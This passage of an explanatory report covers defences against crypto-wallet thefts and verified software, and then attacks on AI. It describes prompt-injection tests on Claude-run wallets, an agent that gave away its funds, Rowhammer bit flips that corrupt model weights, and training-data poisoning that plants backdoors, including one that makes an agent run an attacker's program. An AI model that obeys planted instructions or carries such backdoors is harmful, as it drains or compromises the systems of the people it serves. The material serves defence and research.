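The most direct remedy for the Bybit attack is to show each signer the real transaction on a device that the attacker can't alter. An existing standard lets hardware wallets display a transaction's fields in readable form, but Rivas and colleagues point out that it doesn't decode nested instructions, which is where the attackers hid theirs. The researchers suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler contract that did only what the company needed. A device could then have shown something like "Send 30,000 ether to the warm wallet", and the contract would have had no function for running an outside program.

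Trail of Bits recommends a further check on a separate, secure computer. A program there calculates a code, called a hash, from the transaction the signer intends to make. The signer compares it with the hash on the hardware wallet. If the two differ, the transaction has been swapped. The signer doesn't need to understand the transaction but must carefully compare a long string of characters every time. Rivas and colleagues think companies should plan for people to sign without reading.

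Like any approval prompt, a trusted screen helps only if a person reads it, which is unlikely when an AI agent makes hundreds of small payments a day.

### Three approvals that depended on one page

Requiring several people to approve a transaction protects against one dishonest or careless person. Suppose each signer would miss a substituted transaction one time in ten (an invented figure). If three signers check independently, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if they all trust the same web page, a single change to that page can mislead all three, and the second and third signatures add very little protection.

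Bybit's signers had separate devices and keys, but they relied on one supplier's page to know what they were signing. At least one approver should therefore check the transaction with different software. The same applies to AI reviewers, because three copies of a model that read the same false document will probably make the same mistake.

One approver could also be a program with fixed rules. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that compares each transaction with the company's policies. The service would need to hold one of the required keys and refuse to sign transactions that violate those policies. Safe's contract accepted any transaction with enough valid signatures, no matter who submitted it, so a service that only flagged violations could not have stopped the theft.

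### Caps and delays

A cap limits how much a wallet can pay, and an allowlist limits whom it can pay. Both work without detecting that an attacker has deceived the agent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) argues that a check of the amount and recipient gives the same result however the attacker persuaded the agent. Such a check would also catch honest mistakes. The paper describes a stranger who asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 and received all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate.

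*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested such limits on wallets run by two Claude models, a version of Opus and the smaller Haiku. Each model did ten tasks, six of which contained hidden hostile instructions. Both models ignored a forged invoice, and Opus resisted most of the other attacks. Haiku tried to follow two of them, but a safety filter stopped it. Both models proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a bridge is a service that moves tokens between blockchains) because the documentation recommended it. An allowlist blocked the deposit, and so did a separate program that checks transactions against fixed rules. In a scripted version of the same attack, language models acting as judges approved the deposit.

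The experiment shows that a simple list can stop a payment that a capable model considers legitimate. It can't show how often an agent would lose money, because each model did each task only once and the researchers had told both models that the blockchain was a test, which may have made the models more careful.

Choosing the right limit is hard. A cap of $1,000 per payment doesn't stop an attacker who orders 500 payments, so the total needs its own cap, as with active insulin. An allowlist is easy to maintain for a company that pays the same suppliers every month, but it would keep an agent that shops around from buying from new sellers. An ordinary spending cap would not have stopped the Bybit attack, because the decisive transaction moved no money and instead replaced the program that would have enforced the cap.

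Trail of Bits also recommends a delay before funds move. The attackers emptied Bybit's wallet in less than three minutes, so even an hour's delay could have given staff time to react. But the delay would have had to cover changes to the wallet's program as well as payments, and someone would have had to check the pending transaction on the blockchain itself, not on Safe's page. Delays also cost money in trading, where prices can change within seconds. A common compromise is to let small payments through immediately and hold large or unusual ones.

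### Separating the agent's instructions from its funds

In both the Grok and aixbt thefts, anyone who could write text for the agent could spend its money. In a safer design, different people and systems control the wallet's limits, so staff who edit the agent's instructions and strangers who write to it cannot change its spending cap or its list of approved recipients. An intruder in the dashboard could then order only payments within those limits.

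The limits should also be enforced outside the agent's own software. Bankr lost its earlier protection when it updated its bot, whereas a limit enforced by the wallet would have stayed in place. But the limits apply only to payments that pass through the wallet, so an agent that knows the password to a second account can spend from that one instead.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

A bank can hold a suspicious payment for review, and after a fraudulent transfer it can ask the recipient's bank to freeze and return the money. This doesn't always work, especially if the thief has already withdrawn the money. On a public blockchain like Ethereum, a confirmed payment is normally final, and no bank or court can simply cancel it.

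Victims then depend on companies that handle the money later. The FBI asked exchanges and other services to block transactions from the thieves' addresses, but the thieves had already spread some of the assets over thousands of addresses. Some researchers estimated that Bybit had recovered more than $100 million within five days, or about 7 percent of the stolen assets. Bybit took out a loan to cover the shortfall and told customers that they would not lose money.

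A company can give an AI more freedom when payments are reversible, because the company can correct some mistakes afterwards. If payments are irreversible, nearly all the protection has to come before they are made.

### What financial authorities said in 2026

The ability to reverse payments helps little if an attack disables the bank's systems. In July the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, described scenarios that included coordinated attacks on payments and settlement. It warned that large disruptions could cause runs on institutions that seemed less secure, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). The board expects AI to strengthen defences eventually but to favour attackers in the short to medium term, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten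 Financial System* (2026).

In May, the FCA, which regulates British financial firms, said in a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury that current AI models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyberattacks, and work faster and more cheaply. In August, the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, called AI-related cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that the board told firms to prepare for disruption at several companies at once.

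The European Central Bank (ECB) asked the banks it supervises directly for specific plans by 31 October. Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, made the request in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to the banks' chief executives. Buch wrote that AI greatly increases the speed and scale of risks but doesn't introduce entirely new ones, and asked banks to repair flaws faster, watch their networks more closely and check their suppliers.

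Faster repairs are also risky, because a bank that installs an update overnight without testing it could cause the outage it was trying to prevent. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities noted in August that defenders have to validate their changes carefully while attackers can act immediately, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

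Faster updates would probably not have stopped the thefts from Bybit or Grok's wallet, since neither is known to have depended on a missing update. Other parts of Buch's letter are more relevant. Buch writes that banks should assume attackers will get past their outer defences, and should apply least privilege. Banks also remain fully accountable for the risks of services they outsource, so a bank in Bybit's position would be accountable even though the attack came through a supplier's laptop.

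## A military helicopter with mathematically proved software

The Bybit thieves got in through a supplier. In February 2017, engineers in Arizona tested whether a helicopter could withstand a similar attack, with hostile software already running its camera. The camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into airspace the testers had declared off limits, but the helicopter kept to its course. It was flying itself, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

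The test was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build vehicles that resist hacking. The helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, is about 10 metres long. It ran conventional software, not a neural network.

### How the helicopter became harder to hack

A red team is a group of professional hackers who attack a system so that its owners can repair it. DARPA hired one to attack the helicopter and a hobby quadcopter before anyone had improved them. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team had little difficulty with either. The quadcopter's radio link had no encryption, so the team could hijack it. Breaking into the helicopter took less than an hour because of configuration problems and memory errors in components from other companies.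 By the end of that attack, in 2013, the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

The University of Minnesota and four companies and research groups then rebuilt the software. The work on both aircraft took four and a half years and cost $18 million, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers tried each technique on the quadcopter first, and that Boeing's engineers then applied it to the helicopter, which only they could access.

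The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls, while the mission computer communicates with the ground and runs equipment such as the camera. The engineers first moved the mission computer's existing software onto seL4, a kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness. A kernel is the core of an operating system and decides which program may use which memory and hardware. This step let the engineers divide the software into separate compartments, although it added no security by itself. They then rewrote the most important parts in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many memory errors.

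Cofer and colleagues didn't prove all of the software. The camera kept its ordinary Linux software, and the flight computer kept a commercial operating system. They considered this acceptable because the flight computer could communicate with the outside world only through the mission computer.

### What a proof is

Suppose a drone must fly between 20 and 120 metres above the ground. A short program checks every altitude that the operator requests:

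- If the request is below 20, use 20.
- If the request is above 120, use 120.
- Otherwise, use the request.

The specification requires the result to be between 20 and 120. A tester could try a few thousand requests, but a 32-bit whole number has about 4.3 billion possible values. A proof covers all of them by dividing them into three cases. If the request is below 20, the result is 20, and if it is above 120, the result is 120. Both results are allowed. Any other request is already between 20 and 120, and the program uses it unchanged. Every request falls into one of these cases, so the program always meets its specification.

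Proofs about real software can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and people make mistakes in them. Engineers therefore write the proofs in a formal language so that a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the ones before.

The proof shows only that the program meets its specification. A program that answered 50 to every request would meet it too, so the specification needs a second rule requiring the program to leave permitted requests unchanged. The proof also assumes that every request is a whole number. Many programs use a number format that includes a special value, "not a number", which can result from dividing zero by zero. Any test of whether this value is above or below a number is false, so if the program used this format, it would skip its first two rules and pass the value on to the autopilot.

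### How seL4 keeps programs apart

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code. Its main proof shows that the code does exactly what the specification says, and further proofs show that the kernel keeps programs apart if the designer sets it up properly.

A program running on seL4 needs a capability for everything it uses. A capability is a record that identifies something, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and lists what the program may do with it. The kernel stores these records, so a program can't forge one. A program can't stop another program without the right capability.

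*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes two of the further proofs. One shows that no program can gain more access than the designer's policy allows, and the other shows that no program can change data unless the policy allows it to.

The helicopter's camera software ran in its own compartment. The engineers expected its Linux system to have security holes, so they gave the red team full control of the compartment, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. The red team also had the source code and design documents for the whole system.

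An attacker in that compartment might try to send the flight computer a new route, but the compartment has no capability for that connection, so the kernel blocks the attempt. The attacker might then try to alter the memory of the mission manager, the program that handles the route, but the compartment has no capability for that memory either. It can only send the mission manager messages through a channel the designers opened for camera data, and the mission manager checks what arrives, so the attacker can send false camera data but can't give orders.

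The red team didn't break out. In a second attack, an infected USB device put a virus in the helicopter's data-logging software, but the virus failed to spread to the camera. DARPA says two test pilots were on board during the attacks, so the agency must have been fairly confident of the result.

The engineers who built the software also wrote the papers about it, but the red team worked for DARPA and had good reason to look for vulnerabilities. It found none that it could exploit in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. In its final report, the team called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack". The exceptions include radio jamming, which no software can prevent, so the engineers could only specify what the aircraft should do when it loses contact.

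### When the assumptions are wrong

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the kernel's verified code since the team completed the main proof in 2009. The code is public, so outsiders could have reported one. But the project has found small defects in every kind of unverified code around the verified code, including code that relies on assumptions about the hardware or the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions).

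A proof about software assumes that the hardware works as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory, even if the kernel's code was correct. The proof also applies only if the chip runs the software that engineers verified. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a flaw in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks whether software is genuine. The flaw could let the chip run unverified software.

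Proved software can also depend on unproved programs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a file-compression program that its developers had verified in the proof language Lean. The tests found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run.

The specification may also omit something important. HACMS treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft, because a military operator might have a good reason for it. Cofer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity. Bybit's wallet had the same problem when it carried out an order with three valid signatures. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes another attack on drones that threatens both the HACMS approach and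 software that monitors messages in flight.

Finally, someone has to configure the system correctly. seL4 can't keep two programs apart if the designer has given one of them permission to alter the other. A system like the helicopter's contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to set up reliably by hand, so the HACMS tools generated the configuration from the design. Outside research projects, owners often leave protections switched off, as happened with the firmware checks at the Polish wind and solar farms.

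### False satellite positions

Proved software can also fly a drone into the ground if the sensors give it false readings. Most drones work out their position from GPS or similar satellites. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its location, and the receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate how far away the satellite is. With signals from four satellites, the receiver can calculate its position and correct its clock.

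The signals are faint when they reach the ground, and ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from. An attacker can therefore transmit stronger imitations, which is called spoofing. Small differences in timing matter because a radio signal travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second. If the attacker delays all the signals equally, the receiver only gets the time wrong. To change the apparent position, the attacker has to shift each signal by a different amount so that they all agree on one false position. This is another form of false data injection. Like a grid operator's state estimation, the receiver accepts false measurements if they agree with each other.

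In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a small helicopter drone at White Sands in New Mexico, in a test for the US government. From several hundred metres away, they made the hovering drone appear to be rising, so the autopilot descended to correct the error. A human pilot had to take over to prevent a crash.

The altitude program described earlier would not have helped. Suppose the operator requests 50 metres and the program correctly passes on 50. If the satellite signals make the drone appear 30 metres higher than it is, the autopilot settles at a true height of 20 metres. If the error grows to 50 metres, the drone hits the ground while its display still shows 50. The proof remains valid because it covers only the requested altitude, not the drone's actual height.

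Each of the several countermeasures has a weakness. Military satellite signals use encryption that makes them hard to imitate, and Europe's Galileo system now adds digital signatures to a civilian signal, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. A receiver with several antennas can check whether signals come from satellites spread across the sky or from a single transmitter, but the extra equipment is a problem on a very small drone.

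A drone can also compare its satellite position with other sensors. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure its movements without any outside signal, so they can reveal a sudden false jump in position. But their errors build up over time, so an attacker who shifts the false position slowly may go undetected. A radar or laser pointed at the ground measures height directly, and the drone can compare camera images with stored maps, though not in fog or over open water. Combining these sensors makes the attack much harder, provided the software doesn't default to the satellite position when the sensors disagree.

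Radio equipment suitable for spoofing costs a few hundred dollars, so a lone attacker can afford it. But keeping a moving drone deceived without causing a suspicious jump takes skill, and the attacker must know fairly accurately where the drone is.

### Proofs are getting cheaper

Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). That is about 20 lines of proof for every line of the kernel. Few companies could justify that much work for a thermostat, or even for most aircraft software.

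AI can now write many of these proofs. Models make mistakes, but Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that these matter little here, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. People then need to trust only the checker, which is much smaller, and the specification.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is ready-made code that many programs share, for example to decompress files or read images. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines, or 900 times as many as for seL4.

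The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications that covered every input up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code).

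Claude also found and repaired bugs that testing had missed for years. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, one bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Random testing is very unlikely to find such a case.

These proofs establish much less than seL4's. A decompression library that always returned the wrong file would pass, unless an assertion checked the contents. The proofs also apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, on a particular type of processor, in a simulated version of Linux. Comparing the project's effort directly with seL4's 20 person-years would therefore be misleading. But memory errors helped the red team take over the original helicopter, and ruling them out in widely used code would remove a common way for attackers to break in.

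Writing the specification is still difficult. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known logic bugs, errors where software breaks a rule it should follow. In code reviews, the model found 11 when it had to work out the rules from the code and 20 when researchers supplied them. AI can probably help write specifications too, but someone still has to decide what the software should do. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't foresee everything that will happen once a program is in use.

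### Why a neural network has no full specification

Two rules were enough to specify the altitude program. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a neural network that recognises people in a drone's camera images, because it would have to define, for every possible combination of pixels, whether the image shows a person. If engineers could write such a rule, they wouldn't need the network. Instead, they train the network on labelled images, and the labels give the right answer only for those images.

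Engineers can still prove some things about a network. One common property, called local robustness, starts with an image x and a small number ε. It says that the network f gives the same answer for any altered image x′ in which no pixel has changed by more than ε:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

This protects against faint interference with that image. It doesn't show that the original answer was right, and it doesn't cover a sign or sticker that greatly changes a few pixels. Someone would also have to prove it separately for each image, including images the drone hasn't captured yet.

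Designers can treat the network as the HACMS engineers treated the camera software, as a component that might be wrong or hostile. They can run it in its own compartment and send its altitude requests through the short program above. The drone will then never receive an order to fly at 5 metres, whatever altitude the network requests. But such limits don't prevent the network from making a bad choice within them. For a weapon, the worst mistake may be to attack the wrong target, and an order to do so could comply with every limit on height, speed and location.

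### Security gaps in the US Army's new command system

Most military software gets far less scrutiny than one helicopter's software got under HACMS. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and includes some AI applications. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and other companies.

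In an internal memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army chief technology officer, called the prototype "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance. The system kept no record of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others had more than 200 possible flaws each. The memo described "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

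Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version and that it had already dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which could be true but doesn't answer the complaint about access to the whole system. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, said the memo had helped the Army to prioritise and reduce the risks. Prototypes often have security gaps, and internal reviews are meant to find them early, but these gaps were basic. Giving every user access to everything violates least privilege, and the Army could have avoided that without a mathematical proof.

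By the summer of 2026 the Army had changed its procedures. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials said every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before soldiers use it, and that scanning continues afterwards. During one test, monitoring software detected an application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it. The Army also made vendors redesign the login, because soldiers in moving vehicles had to keep typing long passwords while wearing combat gloves.

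These are real improvements, though scans mainly find the kinds of flaws their designers expected. Isolating an application after it behaves oddly also gives an attacker some time to act, whereas seL4 limits a hostile program from the start. The Army couldn't realistically prove all of NGC2 correct, because it is far larger than the helicopter's software and changes constantly. The Army could still use a proved kernel to separate the applications, which would limit the damage from a vendor's poor security.

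The Army is also under pressure to move quickly. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, an official says that the greater danger to national security is moving too slowly. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that Anduril will lead work on the system's shared data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says the Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. It adds that an Army evaluation of a test in early 2026 listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future tests, so it is too early to accept that the security problems are over.

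### Attacking battlefield AI to test it

Code scans can't show whether an enemy could fool the AI itself. To test for this, DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme aims to build a red team that can attack military AI in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* lists several attacks that researchers have shown to be possible, such as poisoning training data, stealing a model and using printed patches to hide objects from a camera. But the agency says the risks to AI on an actual battlefield "remain largely unknown".

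One reason is that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and the surroundings, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). A patch that works under steady light at two metres may fail in dust or at 200 metres, so laboratory results could exaggerate the danger. They could also understate it, because an enemy might combine a patch with jamming or a break-in to the vehicle's network.

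SABER will test ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicle has colour cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. The red team will get more information about the AI in some tests than in others, which should show how much an enemy would gain by stealing the design.

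SABER resembles the start of HACMS, when a red team learned how easily it could take over the two aircraft. The HACMS engineers could then prove that the new kernel kept programs apart, but SABER's red team can only show that particular attacks succeed or fail. SABER will be most useful if it tests attacks on several sensors together, as DARPA has told applicants to expect. For example, a painted pattern might hide a truck from a colour camera while a thermal camera still detects the heat of its engine.

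## AI models altered by memory faults or poisoned training data

A painted pattern fools an AI only while the camera can see it, but an attacker who changes the AI itself can do more lasting damage. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and training sets these weights. An attacker can therefore change what an AI does without touching its code, either by altering the weights in a computer's memory or by tampering with the training data.

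### Flipping a bit without touching it

Memory chips store each bit, a 0 or a 1, as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every row of cells many times a second. Opening one row over and over makes cells in nearby rows leak faster. If a cell's charge changes enough before the next refresh, its bit flips. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets attackers change data they have no permission to write. It also breaks the assumption in software proofs that memory keeps whatever the program stored there.

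Researchers have used Rowhammer against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to use it on the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. To flip a bit, they had to open a row at least 12,300 times within about 22 milliseconds. The memory's defence tracked up to 16 busy rows and refreshed their neighbours early, so the researchers got past it by opening 17 or more rows in turn. They attacked four sections of memory on an NVIDIA A6000 card for about 30 hours each and flipped eight bits in total. They found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards.

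### How one bit ruins a network

Eight bits out of hundreds of billions would hardly matter in a photograph, but they can matter a great deal in a weight. Many models store each weight in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent e, and ten give a fraction f. The size of the weight is

2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, e is 14, or 01110 in binary, and f is 0.

| Bit that flips | e | f | New weight |
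|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 14 | 1 | about 0.5005 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 30 | 0 | 32,768 |

The highest exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. An input that should have added 0.5 to a total now adds 32,768 and swamps the contributions of all the other weights.

Lin and colleagues tried four of their bit flips on five image-recognition networks. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit and cut average accuracy from 71 percent to less than 0.1 percent, about as good as guessing among the 1,000 categories. The other two hit bits in the fraction and made almost no difference. These are the worst results from 50 attempts. The researchers moved the model in memory between attempts so that the flip hit a different weight. But eight attempts were usually enough to destroy nearly all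 of a network's accuracy.

An attack like this can disable an AI but not control what it does. It is also easy to notice that a network recognises almost nothing, at least if somebody checks its answers before a machine acts on them.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim's model. An ordinary user account is enough, and some data centres let customers take turns on one GPU. The attacker must also get the model's weights into a part of memory with a weak bit. The researchers managed this because a popular memory manager immediately reassigns freed memory to the next program that requests it.

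Cloud operators are therefore more at risk than home users, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with catastrophic effects*. The same reasoning applies to connected devices. A robot that relies on a rented GPU in a data centre might share that GPU's memory with strangers, which wouldn't happen if it ran its model on its own computer.

Error-correcting memory stopped the 2025 attack. It stores extra bits with each small block of data, which let the card repair one flipped bit and detect two. On the A6000, it takes up about 6 percent of the memory and slows AI programs by 3 to 10 percent, so some operators leave it off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

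### Stronger attacks in 2026

*GPUBreach* showed how an attacker can use flipped bits to take over a whole computer. The researchers first corrupted an entry in the card's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. This gave them access to all the card's memory, and then control of the computer. An attacker with that much access can overwrite any weight in a model. The researchers also changed a single instruction in one of NVIDIA's mathematical libraries while it was in memory, which cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80 percent to zero even though the weights were still correct.

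*GPUBreach* worked only with error correction off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit by accessing memory in a more intense pattern, which produced 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks. There were so many that two or three sometimes landed in the same block of memory. Two flips in a block crash the card, which happened about once an hour on an A6000 with error correction on. Three can look like a single flip, so the card changes the wrong bit and keeps running. The researchers used such errors to take over the computer. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

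The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this takeover works on four models of card, but the researchers could switch on error correction only on the A6000, because the others were rented from a provider that didn't offer the option. They found no bit flips on the newer cards they tested or on cards with HBM, a type of memory common in large data centres. NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but no longer as a complete defence. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, the company also advises restricting the card's access to the main computer's memory, watching for unusual numbers of errors and reviewing who shares each card.

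### A hidden trigger planted in memory

An attacker can steer a model by planting a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) used Rowhammer to do this on an Intel processor whose built-in GPU shares memory with the rest of the chip. Many small computers have a similar design, including some that could go into a robot or a camera.

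The attacker first maps the weak bits in the computer's memory and works out which weights to change. When the victim's program loads its model, the attacker pauses it and moves the chosen weights onto the weak bits. The attacker then lets the program continue, pauses it again just before the model runs, and flips the bits. In tests on three image-recognition networks, each in two number formats, images with the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 88.9 percent of the time on average. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.3 percent, so a casual user might not notice anything wrong.

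The Rowhammer attack requires a lot of access. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker already runs a program on the machine, knows the model and can pause the victim's program. On most systems, only someone with the same user account or administrator rights can pause another program, and that person could often tamper with the AI more simply. Rowhammer's advantage is that it leaves the model's file unchanged. It alters the weights in a temporary copy of the file that the operating system keeps in memory. This copy can outlast the program, so restarting only the program might not help. Restarting the computer would reload the correct weights from the disk but also erase the evidence.

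Robot-control models are also vulnerable to bit flips. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that some designs took more flips to disrupt than others, and that the damage was concentrated in the part of the model that produces movements. A manufacturer that can't protect all of a model's memory could reasonably protect that part first.

### 250 poisoned documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor during training without access to the victim's computer, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. A poisoned document can affect everything the finished model does, whereas the hostile calendar invitation worked only when the assistant read it.

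*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with an excerpt from a real one, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure.

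Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data was enough to compromise models of every size tested, but adding 100 was not. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the total. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. An attacker could write 250 documents in an afternoon with the help of a chatbot.

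Making a model produce gibberish is far from making it commit sabotage. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they thought more complicated behaviour might take more documents. In a separate experiment, they trained finished models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. But that attack requires access to the smaller, more carefully chosen data that developers use late in training, which a stranger can't influence just by publishing a web page.

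### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to 4 billion weights to operate a computer by typing commands. Poisoned documents in the pretraining data taught the models to download and run a program from the attacker's website whenever a file's location contained the word "anthropic". All later training used clean data. The trigger would occur naturally on the target company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to deliver it.

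The backdoor survived, and the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of the test requests that contained the trigger. The smallest did so for 13.1 percent, which suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable. The largest model's rate fell to 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix, generally worked better than imitation conversations and are also harder to filter out.

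Most of these tests used about 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents in the earlier study, or 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens. At 0.0005 percent, close to the amount in the 250 documents, the largest model still produced the command in some tests. These results weaken the hope that clean training at the end will remove a backdoor, though nobody knows how they apply to the much larger models that companies sell.

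An attacker might be able to get that much text into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 percent of one widely used training collection. Hu and colleagues needed less than that, but Wikipedia's volunteers might notice and reverse so many edits.

### Poisoned robots

Robots that learn from recorded demonstrations can acquire backdoors too. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes a physical robot that carried out a long sequence of movements the attacker had chosen when a blue cube was in view and the command contained a certain phrase. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack that took control of a real robot's movements by poisoning only 1 percent of the training data.

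The trigger can be invisible. In *State Backdoor* (2026), it was the robot arm's starting position, so searching the training images for a suspicious object would have found nothing. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in tests covering five models and five real-world tasks, and the robots did their normal work as well as before.

The researchers controlled the training in all these experiments. A real attacker would have to contribute to a shared collection of demonstrations, work for the company that records them, or publish a poisoned model for others to download.

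### What each defence misses

No single defence covers the whole path from the training data to the weights in memory.

| Defence | A replaced weights file | Bits flipped in memory | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | Detects it | Misses them after loading | Misses it |
| Hardware attestation | Detects it if the report covers the weights | Usually misses them | Misses it |
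| Error-correcting memory | Misses it | Repairs single flips | Misses it |
| Records of data origin | Miss it | Miss them | Help if the source looks suspicious |
| Tests for hidden triggers | May detect it | Miss them if done before the attack | May detect it |

To sign a model, the developer hashes its weights and signs the hash with a secret key. A device can then check that the weights it received are the ones the developer signed. The signature proves that nobody has changed the weights since they were signed, but it doesn't show whether the training data was poisoned, so a developer can unknowingly give a poisoned model a valid signature.

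A device that checks the signature only when it loads the model would miss the bits that *BridgeHammer* flips afterwards. The device could also hash the weights in memory at regular intervals, but this takes time and leaves gaps between checks. These repeated checks would still miss the altered library in *GPUBreach*, because the weights there were correct.

With hardware attestation, a security chip records hashes of the software that a device loads and signs a report with a key that stays inside the chip. A waterworks could require this report before letting an AI connect to a pump. The report can also cover the AI model's weights. But it normally describes the device as it was at start-up, and it is only as trustworthy as the chip, which can have flaws like the one in Caliptra.

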